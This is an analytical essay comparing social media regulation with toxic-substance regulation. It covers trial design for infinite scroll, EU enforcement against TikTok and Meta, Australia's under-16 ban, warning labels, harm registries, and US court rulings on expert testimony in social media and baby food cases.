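Suppose an app shows posts in pages of 20, with a button for the next page, and the company wants to replace the pages with infinite scroll. It recruits 50 pupils aged 13 to 17 at each of 400 schools. Half the schools, chosen at random, get infinite scroll, and the other half keep the pages as the comparison group. Everyone has the same recommender system. The company assigns whole schools rather than individual pupils because a pupil who is still posting at 1am may keep friends awake.

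The main outcome is sleep, measured by the longest overnight gap in phone use. The families agree to let researchers record use of the whole phone, since a pupil might leave the app at midnight and open YouTube. The trial lasts 12 weeks, long enough for the novelty to wear off and for a change in sleep to show, but too short for the regulator to learn much about depression.

The regulator has to decide in advance how much lost sleep is tolerable. Say it chooses an average of five minutes a night, which is a value judgement like the EPA's choice of two IQ points for lead. Suppose also that pupils' average sleep has a standard deviation of 60 minutes, and that pupils at the same school are slightly alike, with a correlation of 0.02. The 20,000 pupils then provide as much information as about 10,100 unrelated ones, or 5,050 in each group:

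$$\text{standard error} = 60\sqrt{\frac{2}{5{,}050}} \approx 1.2 \text{ minutes}$$

The margin of error is about twice that, or 2.3 minutes. What happens next depends on who has to prove what:

| Sleep lost with infinite scroll | 95% confidence interval | If the company must show the loss is under 5 minutes | If the regulator must show it is over 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 minutes | −0.3 to 4.3 | Release | Release |
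| 4 minutes | 1.7 to 6.3 | No release | Release |
| 8 minutes | 5.7 to 10.3 | No release | No release |

The burden of proof matters only in the middle row. A company that bears it has a reason to run a large trial, because a small one would have a wide interval that is hard to fit under the limit. A NOAEL gives companies a reason to run small trials instead.

An independent committee would review the results after four and eight weeks. It would stop the trial and restore the pages if the loss were more than three standard errors above the limit, or about 8.6 minutes. The threshold is that high because repeatedly checking noisy data eventually produces a false alarm. The committee would also stop the trial if hospital admissions for self-harm were clearly more common at the schools with infinite scroll.

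An average could still hide a large effect on a few pupils. In *Social Media Harm Abatement*, Lubin, Liu and colleagues (2025) want companies to report results separately for the most engaged users, such as the top 1 per cent. In this trial that would be 200 pupils, with a margin of error of 17 minutes. The company would need to recruit about 2,200 heavy users to reduce the margin to five minutes. It should identify heavy users by their use before the trial, because infinite scroll may turn some pupils into heavy users.

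Rare harms are even harder to detect. If none of the 10,000 pupils with infinite scroll suffered a particular injury, the true rate could still be as high as 3 in 10,000. Among the roughly 13 million American teenagers on Instagram, that would be about 3,900 injuries. A pass should therefore be provisional, and some schools should keep the pages for another year so that researchers can continue the comparison.

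The bigger practical problem is that companies make thousands of changes at once, as Lubin and colleagues point out, and no regulator could supervise a 12-week trial of each. A regulator would have to reserve trials for features likely to alter how long or how late people use an app. Infinite scroll is already everywhere, so a real trial would have to bring back separate pages for half the schools. The trial might underestimate the harm, because removing a feature does not necessarily undo its effects, as the trial of X's algorithmic feed suggested.

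### Restricting a design feature

Regulators often restrict some uses of a substance and leave others alone. They took lead out of petrol and household paint but still allow it in car batteries. A regulator could likewise forbid infinite scroll on children's accounts, or after 10pm, and otherwise allow it. Where it was forbidden, users would reach the end of a page and have to choose to load more.

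Article 34 of the DSA requires the largest platforms to assess the "systemic risks" of their services, and Article 35 requires them to reduce those risks with measures that are reasonable, proportionate and effective. The DSA does not give these platforms a list of forbidden features. Pałka and Ilczuk (2026), in *Social media and mental harms under the Digital Services Act*, argue that these duties cover individuals' mental well-being, public mental health and the fundamental right to mental integrity. On their reading, the Commission needs no new law to act against design that keeps people scrolling longer than they want.

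The Commission seems to agree. On 6 February 2026 it issued a preliminary finding that TikTok's design broke the DSA. *The EU Wants to Label 'Addictive Design' a Systemic Risk* (Stokel-Walker, 2026) reports the Commission's view that constantly rewarding users with new videos could put them into "autopilot mode". The Commission suggested that TikTok disable infinite scroll over time, introduce effective screen-time breaks and change its recommender system. TikTok called the findings "categorically false". In July the Commission reached a similar preliminary view of Facebook and Instagram. According to *EU demands Facebook and Instagram dismantle 'addictive' design features* (Euronews, 2026), the Commission objected to infinite scroll and autoplay, and thought Meta had done too little about the risks to users' mental health.

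These are accusations, which the companies can answer before the Commission decides. If it confirms them, it can fine a company up to 6 per cent of its global turnover. The maximum for TikTok's parent company, ByteDance, would be about $11 billion, based on the revenue of up to $186 billion it reportedly hoped for in 2025. The process is slow, and it takes much longer to establish that a company has done a bad assessment than that it has done none. The Commission opened its investigation of TikTok in February 2024 and took two years to reach a preliminary finding on infinite scroll, while the TikTok Lite case was over in less than four months.

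A third preliminary finding, on 6 November, shows what a bad one might look like. It concerns both the videos and how the app presents them. The more someone watches videos about sadness or body image, the more of them TikTok's For You feed recommends, according to the European Commission's *Commission preliminarily finds TikTok’s ‘For You’ feed in breach*. Each video may be harmless and within TikTok's rules, but the Commission thinks endless repetition can damage the mental health of minors and vulnerable adults. TikTok called the findings "fundamentally inaccurate", according to Euronews' *EU tells TikTok to change 'harmful' For You feed* (2026).

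TikTok assessed the risk of repeated content in 2025, and *Can the EU Make TikTok Take Responsibility for Its Rabbit Holes?* (Isola, 2026) reviews its report. TikTok put repeated content in a broad category with overlong use and social comparison, and gave the whole category one set of ratings. It rated the severity "Medium-High" and the probability "Likely", and judged that its safeguards reduced the overall risk from "Medium-High" to "Medium". This assessment has the form of a chemical risk characterisation, but it isn't based on a dose-response relationship and includes little information about what users actually saw.

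The evidence for the safeguards is worse. TikTok's main safeguard is software that breaks up runs of similar videos, but TikTok does not state in the report how much repetition the software allows. To support the "Medium" rating, TikTok counted the videos it had removed for breaking its rules on suicide, self-harm and dangerous challenges. The software deals with videos that do not break the rules, so, as Isola points out, the count does not measure whether it works. TikTok also measured its tools for users by how many people had adopted them, which is like a factory reporting how many filters it had bought but not its emissions.

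A regulator could ask TikTok for the missing number, for example how many 14-year-olds saw five or more videos about sadness in a row last month, and whether that number fell when TikTok changed its software. Someone would have to decide which videos were about sadness, but TikTok's software must already identify them to space them out.

### An off switch for adults

The Commission now wants rules that name specific design features. For minors, the KIDS Act would restrict infinite scroll, some reward mechanisms and notifications during sleeping hours. Fernandes and Palumbo (2026), in *From Buzzword to Legal Category*, note that the KIDS Act and the proposed Digital Fairness Act are the first EU legislative texts to use "addictive design" in their operative provisions.

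The Digital Fairness Act, which the Commission proposed on 11 November 2026, is a consumer law that also covers adults. Companies would have to let users switch off features that are designed to encourage compulsive use, or that could reasonably be expected to (Stanciuc, *Digital Fairness Act*, 2026). Article 17 mentions autoplay, uninterrupted scrolling and engagement streaks, which reward people for coming back every day. The Commission could fine companies up to 6 per cent of worldwide turnover in some cross-border cases, and the rules would apply 12 months after the law enters into force (EU Internet Law & Policy Blog, *The Digital Fairness Act*, 2026). Parliament and the member states had not yet taken positions on the proposal in mid-November.

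The Commission considered having these features off by default for everyone but rejected the idea, partly because it might disrupt business models and spoil the experience for consumers, according to *The EU Promises Digital Fairness* (Domínguez de Olazábal, 2026). Domínguez de Olazábal, who works for the campaign group European Digital Rights, compares the off switch to cookie banners, which companies made so tiresome that people blamed the law. In the Commission's consultation, 58 per cent of those who wanted EU action on addictive design preferred to opt in to such features. This figure is a weak guide to public opinion because it leaves out everyone who opposed action or didn't respond.

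The evidence that defaults matter is better. When one American company began enrolling new staff in its pension plan automatically, 86 per cent took part, compared with 49 per cent of similar staff who had to sign up, though both groups were free to choose. Suppose autoplay reduces users' sleep by ten minutes on average. If it is on by default and one in ten users switches it off, the average gain is one minute. If it is off by default and three in ten switch it on, the average gain is seven minutes. The people who switch it off will also tend to be those who already have some control over their habits.

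On the other hand, an adult who likes autoplay would keep it under the Commission's proposal and would need only a tap to turn it on under the alternative. Together, the two proposed laws would restrict features for children and leave adults to choose. Domínguez de Olazábal also worries that, although the proposal separately bans manipulative design, a company might defend a manipulative feature by pointing to the off switch. She wants the text to rule out that defense.

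If a rule names a particular feature, companies can replace it with another that has a similar effect. When manufacturers took BPA out of plastic bottles and till receipts, some replaced it with a close relative, bisphenol S, which turned out to have similar hormonal effects. A platform that lost infinite scroll could send more notifications. The Commission would be able to update parts of the Digital Fairness Act without new legislation, and Sibony, Esposito and colleagues (2026) welcome this power in *Assessing the EU Digital Fairness Act and Its Promise of Consumer Protection*. Broad wording also helps, but companies may struggle to tell what is allowed, because almost anything that makes an app enjoyable could be expected to encourage somebody's compulsive use.

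### Limiting who is exposed

European rules keep many carcinogens out of products for the general public but allow trained workers to use them. An age limit works the same way, since it leaves the platform unchanged and reduces the number of children who use it. The regulator needs a way to determine users' ages but no evidence about particular features.

Since 10 December 2025, Australia has required TikTok, Instagram, YouTube, Snapchat and other large platforms to take reasonable steps to stop under-16s from having accounts. Researchers led by the University of Newcastle questioned 408 adolescents aged 12 to 17 before the change and three months after it. Xinhua's *Australia's social media ban for under-16s shows limited early impact* (2026) reports that more than 85 per cent of the under-16s were still using restricted platforms, many through their own accounts. About two-thirds had met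 an age check, which usually asked them to declare their age or provide a photograph. Fake accounts were used by 15 to 19 per cent, and someone else's account by 9 to 29 per cent.

Daily use stayed level among 12- and 13-year-olds, fell slightly among 14- and 15-year-olds, and rose among those over 16, whom the law does not affect. Without the law, use by 14- and 15-year-olds might also have risen, in which case the law reduced it by a little more than the observed fall. But the sample is so small that the differences may be due to chance.

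The country's online safety regulator, eSafety, found much the same. More than eight in ten were still on social media after three months, and most 10- to 15-year-olds used it as often as before, according to Asharq Al-Awsat's *Study* (2026). The regulator blamed the companies for not checking ages effectively. It also found that parents knew less about what their children were doing, which is harmful if children who get into trouble on a forbidden app are less likely to tell anyone.

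Governments also worry that children will move to something worse. Holt (2026), in *Australia's social media ban for under-16s has had limited impact so far*, reports that nearly 22 per cent of children were on Pinterest, which the ban does not cover, and found no statistically significant change in their use of AI chatbots. This is only mildly reassuring, because children who are still on Instagram do not need a substitute.

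These results can't settle whether social media harms children, because the Australian law has hardly changed their exposure to it. Similarly, a drug trial that found no effect would not count against the drug if nearly everyone in the placebo group had obtained it. But with so little change in exposure, the law's immediate benefits must be small, however harmful social media is.

Australia's government compares the law to minimum drinking ages, according to iTnews' *Gov defends social media ban after study shows most teens still online* (2026). The comparison is fair up to a point. When American states raised the drinking age, road crashes involving the affected age groups typically fell by about 16 per cent, even though many teenagers kept drinking. But a shop can check a customer at every purchase, whereas many Australian children kept the accounts they already had. The law may do more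 for children who have never joined. *Delaying children’s first use of social media may protect mental health* (Gilbert, 2026) describes research suggesting that the age at which children start may matter as much for their mental health as restrictions on access. It will take years to see whether today's ten-year-olds start later.

Other governments are already moving to restrict children's use of social media. Britain has announced a ban for under-16s, according to LaCasse in *European Commission unveils EU KIDS Act*. The European Commission's proposed KIDS Act would bar children from social media until they are 13 and from opening their own accounts until they are 15. In between, they could have "mini accounts" linked to a parent's, with limited contacts and at most an hour of use a day, according to Smalley (2026) in *European Commission set to push social media restrictions, safety requirements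 into law*.

The one-hour daily cap is the closest thing in any of these laws to a chemical exposure limit, but it would be hard to derive from the evidence. The confidence intervals in the London study were so wide that the data would support a cap of 45 or 90 minutes about as well as one of 60. If each service applies the cap separately, a child with three mini accounts could spend three hours a day on them.

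### Warning labels

A chemical label names the hazard and usually gives precautions, such as wearing gloves. Several American states have taken up the Surgeon General's suggestion of a label for social media. Companies can challenge such labels as forced speech, so platforms may not display a warning even where a law requires one.

- Minnesota's law, passed in 2025 with a start date of 1 July 2026, requires a warning about mental health every time someone opens a platform. The user has to acknowledge it or leave.
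- California's applies to minors from 1 January 2027. They will see a warning for ten seconds when they first open an app each day, unless they dismiss it. After three hours of use they will get one for 30 seconds that they cannot skip, and then another every hour.
- New York's, signed in December 2025, is for platforms with features such as infinite scroll, autoplay and algorithmic feeds. A platform without them needs no warning.

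New York's approach is the most like a chemical label because it identifies something a company could remove. Minnesota's warning will look the same however safe a company makes its app, so it gives the company no reason to improve the app.

The best evidence that warnings change behaviour comes from cigarettes. In a 2016 trial of 2,149 American smokers, researchers put either graphic pictures or ordinary text warnings on their packs for four weeks. Forty per cent of those with the pictures tried to quit, compared with 34 per cent of the others. The effect is modest but worthwhile, because the warnings cost little. However, the smokers already knew that smoking kills and that they should quit, whereas a 14-year-old who reads that social media "has not been proved safe" does not learn how large the risk is or how to reduce it.

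Labels have worked less well in settings closer to social media. A 2020 meta-analysis found that disclaimers on retouched or idealised photographs did not protect viewers' body image. A label that called an app addictive might also do harm by making users feel less in control, as the prompts in the Instagram study did.

The Surgeon General cited a survey in which 76 per cent of Latino parents said a warning would prompt them to limit or monitor their children's social media use. But people often don't do what they say they will. The young adults who agreed to limit themselves to an hour a day, for example, did not keep to that limit.

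California's label may work mainly because its 30-second screen, shown after three hours of use, restores the stopping point that infinite scroll removed. Researchers could test whether the wording matters by showing some users the warning and others a blank screen for the same time. If the blank screen worked as well, a rule requiring only a pause would be simpler, and companies could hardly object that the government was making them deliver its opinions.

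### Registries of harm and ranked lists

A registry collects reports of harm and publishes them. Since the late 1980s, the United States has required many factories to report their releases of listed toxic chemicals to a public inventory. The reporting rule set no limits on releases, but reported releases of the chemicals on the original list fell by nearly half in about a decade, partly because companies disliked appearing at the top of local newspapers' lists of polluters. Some of the drop came from changes in how factories estimated their releases.

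Orben and Matias want the public to do the reporting. A parent might report that their 13-year-old daughter had received sexual messages from a stranger through a particular feature. Staff would remove duplicates, check what they could and publish totals. Regulators would use the totals to decide what to investigate. At first, the only change for users would be having somewhere to complain other than the company.

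Such a registry would be good at picking up new kinds of harm but not at measuring how common they are. If it received 500 reports about an app with 20 million users and 100 about an app with two million, the smaller app would have fewer reports but twice the rate, at 50 per million users compared with 25. Reports would also surge after a news story, whether or not the harm had increased. The systems that doctors and patients use to report side effects of medicines have the same problems, so regulators treat those reports as a prompt for a proper study.

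Surveys of a random sample avoid both problems. Lubin and colleagues describe surveys in which the Neely Center at the University of Southern California asks people about bad experiences on each platform they use. Companies have used the same questions internally. The results allow comparisons between platforms. Users of X and Nextdoor, a neighbourhood app, report many bad experiences. Britain also runs a tracker of online experiences.

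Companies' own figures can look very different from survey results. Facebook reported that only 0.08 per cent of views were of posts that broke its rules on bullying, while in a survey 11 per cent of 13- to 15-year-olds said they had been bullied in the past week. These two numbers do not contradict each other. If 0.08 per cent of posts are bullying and they are spread evenly, a teenager who sees 146 posts has an 11 per cent chance of seeing at least one. Company definitions may still miss much of the harm, as Lubin and colleagues infer from such gaps. A registry should publish the share of people affected, which is much more useful to parents than the share of views.

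A ranked list would use this information to help people choose. One model is GreenScreen, which manufacturers use to compare chemicals. It rates each chemical on 18 hazards and assigns it a benchmark from 1 (avoid) to 4 (prefer). A chemical with too many gaps in its data gets a U, for unspecified, so a company cannot earn a good score by leaving out tests. A list of platforms could treat those that withhold data the same way, which is also the idea behind minimum viable evidence.

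A manufacturer can replace one solvent with another, but a girl cannot replace Instagram with a safer app if her friends are all on Instagram. It is also hard to give a platform a single rank, because Snapchat, for example, does well on closeness to friends in the Dutch diary study but badly on blackmail, and there is no obvious way to weigh one against the other. A ranked list of design features would be more useful, since designers, app stores and regulators would be choosing from it, and they would not have to persuade a whole school class to switch apps.

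### Limits on what a platform may optimise

Banning features one at a time leaves the recommender system looking for other ways to increase engagement. Lubin and Gilbert (2023), in *Accountability Infrastructure*, propose to restrict the goal itself. Companies would measure the effects of their products on population health, and apply a "do no harm" standard to those measures alongside their targets for growth. In symbols, a company now chooses the design $x$ with the most engagement $E(x)$. Under the proposal it would

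$$\text{maximise } E(x) \quad \text{subject to} \quad H_k(x) \le H_k(\text{current design}) \text{ for every harm } k$$

where $H_k$ might be the share of teenagers who use the app after midnight, or who have seen something that made them feel worse about themselves. In one of Instagram's own surveys, 21 per cent of 13- to 15-year-olds had seen such content in the past week. Suppose Instagram tests two new ways of ranking posts. One raises time on the app by 10 per cent and that figure to 24 per cent, and the other raises time by 5 per cent and lowers the figure to 20 per cent. A company that cared only about engagement would choose the first. Under the rule it would have to choose the second, which would still leave it better off than before.

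Facebook once did something like this voluntarily. From 2017 its ranking formula gave emoji reactions, including the angry face, five times the weight of a like. Staff found that posts with many angry reactions were unusually likely to contain misinformation or abuse. In 2020 the company cut the weight of the angry face to zero. According to internal documents that the Washington Post reported on in 2021, users then saw less misinformation and less disturbing content, and were as active as before. So a limit on optimisation can reduce harm with little loss of activity, but with no limit required, Facebook took about three years to make the change.

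Testing each change separately could miss harms that add up, just as testing chemicals one at a time can miss the harm of a mixture. Suppose a company makes 100 changes in a year and each raises distress by 0.001 standard deviations. To detect one of these effects reliably, the company would need about 16 million users in each group, so every change would pass. If the effects add up, distress rises by 0.1 standard deviations, which is more than leaving Facebook improved mood in the largest trial.

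Lubin and colleagues propose a "holdout", a group of users who receive no updates for six or twelve months and are then compared with everyone else. The company would need only about 1,600 people in each group to detect the combined effect of 0.1, and more to measure the effect on the heaviest users. Outside experts would check the company's results and run their own surveys with some of the same questions. That matters because a company under pressure to reduce reports of bad experiences could make the report button harder to find.

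The scheme is meant for settlements and court orders in lawsuits against platforms. In their 1998 settlement with American states, cigarette companies accepted marketing restrictions that courts struck down when a state tried to impose them by law. Outside a settlement, the scheme would need a regulator with access to a company's experiments.

One weakness of the "do no harm" standard is that it accepts the harm a platform already does. A platform that keeps a million children awake would comply as long as it did not keep more of them awake next year. The EPA judged lead in the air by how many IQ points children were losing because of it, rather than by whether the problem was getting worse. A regulator could require the harm measures to fall by a set amount each year, but it would have to justify the amount.

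The holdout also has a weakness, because its members use last year's version of the app but still interact with people who have the current one. If a change makes those people post crueller comments, holdout members will receive them too, and the comparison will understate the harm. A company could reduce the problem by holding back updates from a whole city or a small country.

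## How courts have applied toxic-substance rules to platforms

Most of these controls are new or still proposals, but American families, school districts and states have been suing platforms for years, using methods that lawyers developed for asbestos, drugs and solvents. Two rulings on expert testimony were the opposite of what someone who ranks evidence from hard to soft would expect. In September 2025 a Los Angeles judge relied on a case about diesel exhaust when she let ten experts testify for young people suing social media companies. Five months later a federal judge in California excluded experts who linked lead and arsenic in baby food to autism.

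### General and specific causation

A person who sues over a toxic substance has to prove both general causation, meaning that the product can cause that kind of injury, and specific causation, meaning that it caused their own injury. General causation is close to hazard identification in the 1983 scheme. Regulators don't have to establish specific causation, because they need to know how many people fall ill but not which ones.

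Suppose an illness strikes 10 in 100 unexposed workers and 15 in 100 who breathe a solvent. If the solvent explains the difference, it caused 5 of the 15 cases, but nobody can tell which 5. Each sick worker who breathed it has a one in three chance of being among them, and a civil claimant normally has to show a chance of more than half. In symbols,

$$\text{probability of causation} = \frac{RR - 1}{RR}$$

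where $RR$, the relative risk, is the rate of illness among exposed people divided by the rate among unexposed people. The probability passes one half only when the relative risk passes two. A federal appeals court applied this doubling rule in 1995 to Bendectin, a drug for morning sickness.

Under that rule, the heaviest users among the London pupils would not qualify, because an odds ratio of 1.70 for depression means an even lower relative risk. Girls in Yvonne Kelly's British survey would qualify, because a relative risk of 2.65 gives a 62 per cent probability of causation. But that figure holds only if social media caused the whole difference in risk, which a survey cannot establish. The probability also depends on the claimant, and should be higher for a girl who was well until she opened an account and lower for one with a family history of depression.

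### The judge as gatekeeper

Jurors are poorly equipped to spot flaws in an epidemiological argument, so judges screen experts before a trial. California's standard comes from *Sargon Enterprises v. University of Southern California* (2012), in which a dental implant company's expert had forecast very large lost profits. A judge must exclude an opinion that is speculative, that rests on material experts may not reasonably rely on, or whose reasoning is not supported by that material. The judge may not choose between competing experts or settle a scientific controversy.

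Federal courts decide whether to admit expert testimony under Rule 702 of the Federal Rules of Evidence. The party offering the expert must show that the testimony is more likely than not reliable. Judges consider whether the theory can be tested, whether it has been peer reviewed, how often the method produces errors, and whether other scientists accept it. A 2023 amendment made this burden explicit because some judges had been leaving questions of reliability to juries.

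*Garner v. BNSF Railway* (2024), a California appeal, shows how far a court may let an expert go beyond published studies. A railway worker who had breathed diesel exhaust died of non-Hodgkin's lymphoma, and his son sued. One expert calculated that exposure like the father's would cause 2,864 to 3,875 extra cancers per million people, and concluded that the exposure had probably contributed to his lymphoma. The trial judge excluded him and two other experts because no study had linked diesel exhaust to that cancer.

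The appeal court reversed the decision. It held that an expert does not need a study that reaches the same conclusion, because otherwise the first victims of a new toxin would always lose. Epidemiology finds associations, and someone has to judge whether they are causal. When data are limited, some gap between the data and the conclusion is unavoidable.

This is a lenient standard. About 2 in 100 American men get non-Hodgkin's lymphoma at some point. Even if all those extra cancers were of that type, the exposure would raise the risk by less than a fifth, and under the doubling rule the probability of causation would be at most about one in six.

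California judges still exclude experts. In a 2023 case over the diabetes drug Onglyza, an appeal court upheld the exclusion of an expert who blamed the drug for heart failure. His main evidence was a randomised, double-blind, placebo-controlled trial, the most rigorous kind, but he reasoned poorly from it. The researchers who ran the trial had warned that the finding might be a false positive, and the expert admitted that it could have been chance. He had also disregarded other human studies that found no link.

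### The Los Angeles ruling

The companies that own Facebook, Instagram, Snapchat, TikTok and YouTube asked Judge Carolyn Kuhl to exclude all eleven of the plaintiffs' experts on general causation. Her ruling in *Social Media Cases* (Los Angeles Superior Court, 2025) follows *Garner* closely. *Judge Permits 10 Plaintiffs’ Experts to Testify in Social Media Addiction Cases* (Bronstad, 2025) described it as a big win for the plaintiffs.

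Kuhl limited what some of the ten witnesses could say. Arturo Béjar, a former Facebook engineer, could testify that infinite scroll and notifications encourage excessive use, but not that they cause mental illness. Two others could discuss the companies' internal documents but could not tell the jury what the companies knew or intended. The companies had objected that the documents had not been peer-reviewed, but Kuhl replied that an expert on a drug's side effects would naturally look at the manufacturer's own analyses.

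Kuhl excluded only Lotte Rubaek, a Danish psychologist who treats young people who harm themselves and who had sat on Meta's expert panel on suicide. Rubaek had not reviewed the research systematically and could not explain how she drew a conclusion about notifications or beauty filters from her patients. Kuhl accepted that a clinician can diagnose a patient and say what contributed to that patient's injury, but saying what a product does to young people in general requires a different kind of evidence.

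### Harm from design and harm from posts

Section 230 of the Communications Decency Act, a 1996 federal law, protects websites from liability for what other people post on them. The companies argued that this required excluding all the experts' testimony, because no one can separate the effects of autoplay from the effects of the videos it plays. They pointed out that a blank screen would not keep a teenager from sleeping.

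Kuhl disagreed with the companies and read Section 230 as barring claims that blame a company for publishing a post or failing to remove it, but not every claim in which posts played a necessary part. A girl cannot recover damages on the ground that Instagram carried a video about self-harm, but she can if the app's design was a "substantial factor" in getting her to use it compulsively and that use harmed her. Kuhl cited a 2021 federal appeal about a Snapchat filter that displayed the user's speed on a photograph. Section 230 did not protect Snap in that case because the company had built the filter itself.

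A jury then has to exclude any harm that the posts caused on their own. Kuhl compared this to the case of a woman who becomes depressed after her employer wrongly fires her during her divorce. The jury's task is harder than this comparison suggests, because jurors know people who have lost a job without getting divorced, but none of them has seen Instagram without posts.

Her remaining argument is the weakest. Most of the studies recorded how much people used social media and not what they saw, and Kuhl thought this tended to suggest that design features common to all the platforms caused the harm. It does not, because if each extra hour on an app brought ten more posts about dieting, and only those posts did damage, a survey that ignored content would still find heavy users worse off. Autoplay might have kept them there for the extra hour, which would make it a cause under Kuhl's test, but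 the survey could not show that either.

When asked under oath, one of the experts, the psychiatrist Kara Bagot, could not name offhand a study that had shown people the same posts with different features. Such a study is possible, and the experiment comparing pages with infinite scroll would be one.

### How the experts used the research

Jean Twenge, the psychologist who co-wrote the 47-country study of life satisfaction, relied on national trends, correlations, cohort studies and trials. She said the cohort studies found that social media use led to later depression, and that people in the trials who were assigned to cut down for at least two weeks became less lonely and less depressed. She concluded that social media met all nine of Austin Bradford Hill's criteria for causation.

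The companies replied that Twenge had learned of Hill's criteria from a blog post by another of the plaintiffs' experts and had not said how much weight she gave to each criterion. Kuhl held that a psychologist qualified to study social media is qualified to apply the criteria. She thought an expert has to weigh them if some point towards causation and others do not, but Twenge had found that all nine pointed towards it.

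That gives experts an incentive to claim that all nine of Hill's criteria are met. One of the nine is specificity, meaning that an exposure is associated with one particular disease, but the plaintiffs' experts blamed social media for depression, anxiety, eating disorders, self-harm and lost sleep. An expert who conceded that specificity was poor would have had to explain more than Twenge did. Hill considered none of the nine indispensable, so the concession should have done little to weaken the expert's opinion.

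Gary Goldfield, a Canadian scientist, reviewed five years of meta-analyses and then applied Hill's criteria to mental harm as a whole. The companies objected, citing a 2023 federal ruling on acetaminophen (paracetamol) that excluded experts who had merged autism with attention-deficit/hyperactivity disorder (ADHD) and other conditions. Judge Kuhl distinguished that case because its plaintiffs claimed only those two disorders, while the young plaintiffs before her claimed many kinds of distress. Goldfield had also left out the National Academies' conclusion that research did not show an effect on adolescents' health at the population level. He testified that he had read the conclusion and disagreed with it, and Kuhl found that sufficient.

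Ramin Mojtabai, a psychiatrist and epidemiologist, compared the research to a jigsaw puzzle in which trials, cohort studies and surveys each supply some pieces. The companies called this an invented method, but it closely resembles the remedy Elagali and colleagues propose for plastics, and Kuhl did not object to it. Bagot defended the use of one-off surveys, arguing that researchers cannot run double-blind trials of social media. Researchers cannot blind participants, but they can still randomise them, as the deactivation experiments did, so this is a poor reason to rely on surveys.

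Few of the experts had to state a dose, meaning an amount of social media use that causes harm. Eva Telzer, a neuroscientist, defined "heavy" use as habitual checking that interferes with daily life and did not specify a number of hours. Drew Cingel, who studies children and media, thought that even two minutes might do harm when a teenager should be asleep. The companies wanted the experts to state a figure, but Judge Kuhl said the companies had given no support for requiring one.

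Telzer had also co-written a 2025 paper that called the links between social media and well-being inconclusive. Kuhl left that point, like most of the companies' better ones, for cross-examination. She repeatedly wrote that the defendants had failed to show a method was unreliable, which in practice put the burden of proof on them. With Rubaek, however, she wrote that the plaintiffs had to show the method was reliable.

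### Lead and arsenic in baby food

On 27 February 2026, Judge Jacqueline Scott Corley of the federal court for the Northern District of California ruled on expert witnesses in more than 100 cases that families had brought against makers and sellers of baby food. The families said lead and arsenic in the food had given their children autism or ADHD. *A Recipe for Exclusion* (Brothers, Drosick and colleagues, 2026), a law firm's account of the ruling, describes three main failures.

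The experts could not establish a realistic exposure. A dietitian had estimated how much of the metals children ate, but she used menus that the families' lawyers had written, and nobody explained how the lawyers had chosen the products. Corley called the menus a "black box" and thought it at least as likely as not that the lawyers had picked foods for their high metal content. A second expert used an exposure method that the EPA endorses but applied it to the same menus. The experts on disease and toxicity then relied on her figures.

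No one had studied baby food itself, either. The experts argued they did not need a precise dose, and cited an earlier case about a man-made substance. Corley answered that studies of a man-made substance are necessarily studies of the defendant's product, whereas children take in lead and arsenic from water, soil and many foods. A study that finds harm among children with five micrograms of lead per decilitre of blood does not show that baby food does harm by adding half a microgram.

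The studies also did not match the families' claims. Many looked at exposure before birth, but the children in the lawsuits ate the food between about four months and three years old. Some measured autistic behaviours, but the families' claims were about diagnosed conditions. Corley noted that Hill's criteria follow no formula, but that exposure has to come before the disease. None of the key studies had found a statistically significant link between exposure at the relevant age and diagnosed autism or ADHD.

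The judge did not find that lead is safe for children, and the evidence that it lowers IQ is about as strong as such evidence can be. These families might have found it easier to prove a loss of IQ points, but they claimed autism and ADHD, for which their experts had much less evidence.

### What the two rulings show about hard and soft evidence

| | Baby food, federal court | Social media, Los Angeles |
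|---|---|---|
| Injury claimed | Diagnosed autism or ADHD | Many kinds of mental and emotional harm |
| What the studies measured | Sometimes autistic behaviours | Often self-reported symptoms |
| Exposure claimed | Metals in the defendants' food, after birth | Use of five platforms |
| Exposure studied | Metals from all sources, often before birth | Social media in general, and sometimes other internet use |
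| Amount of exposure | The judge required a realistic level | The judge required no figure |
| Result | Exposure and causation experts excluded | Ten of eleven experts admitted |

Corley asked whether the studies matched the claim, and they didn't. Even a large, careful study that gives strong evidence about lead exposure before birth is weak evidence about lead in puréed carrots. She was not comparing lead with Instagram, so this doesn't show that courts now trust psychology more than toxicology.

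Studies of platforms have an advantage over studies of chemicals, which people may also encounter in soil or drinking water. A study of Instagram users examines Meta's product at the level people actually use it. The advantage shrinks when an expert relies on research into gaming or screen time, as some experts in Los Angeles did.

The plaintiffs in Los Angeles had also claimed a broad injury, which is easier to match with evidence. If Corley had required diagnosed depression and evidence about each feature, several of their experts would have struggled to meet the standard. This standard offers the platforms' critics little reassurance, because it gets easier to meet as the claim gets vaguer.

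The difference between state and federal law explains only part of the contrast. Mealey's *Experts Connecting Metal In Baby Food To ASD/ADHD Out In California Case* (2025) reports that another California judge excluded two experts in a boy's baby food case, one for failing the *Sargon* standard that Kuhl had applied. In the federal social media cases, in the same district as Corley's, Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers admitted much of the plaintiffs' expert testimony under Rule 702.

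*The Social Media MDL Shows Why Rule 702 Must Be Properly Enforced* (2026), by Hollingsworth LLP, a law firm that defends companies, argues that her rulings are just what the 2023 amendment was meant to stop. The defendants had complained that the experts stretched general research on social media, neglected other explanations and did not connect their opinions to particular features. Hollingsworth contrasts her decision with recent cases over a pistol and a blood pressure drug, in which courts excluded experts after checking each step of their reasoning.

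The complaint about features is a good one because few studies have isolated them. The complaint about general research is weaker, since scientists routinely draw conclusions from many imperfect studies, and the *Garner* court was right that causation should be judged from all of them together. Judges could address both points by letting an expert testify that heavy use can cause depression, but not that infinite scroll does unless the expert has evidence about infinite scroll.

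On 30 March 2026, Gonzalez Rogers excluded three opinions from two of the companies' experts before a trial planned for June in a case brought by a Kentucky school district. As a result, the companies could not call experts to testify that social media isn't harmful for children, according to Daily Journal's *Defense experts barred in federal social media addiction trial* (2026).

### Verdicts and settlements

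The first Los Angeles trial was a bellwether, a test case that helps both sides estimate what the remaining cases are worth. On 25 March 2026 the jury found Meta and YouTube liable for harming a young woman who said she had become addicted to their services as a child. Law360's *Meta, YouTube Lose Bid To Void $6M Addiction Verdict* reports that a Los Angeles judge refused to overturn the award. MediaPost's *Judge Rejects Meta And Google Bid To Overturn 'Addiction' Verdict* (2026) dates that ruling to 9 June. Both companies have appealed, YouTube in July, according to ABC News' *YouTube joins Meta in appealing jury verdict over users' social media addiction* (2026). Law360 also reports that Snap and TikTok had settled in January, TikTok on the night before jury selection.

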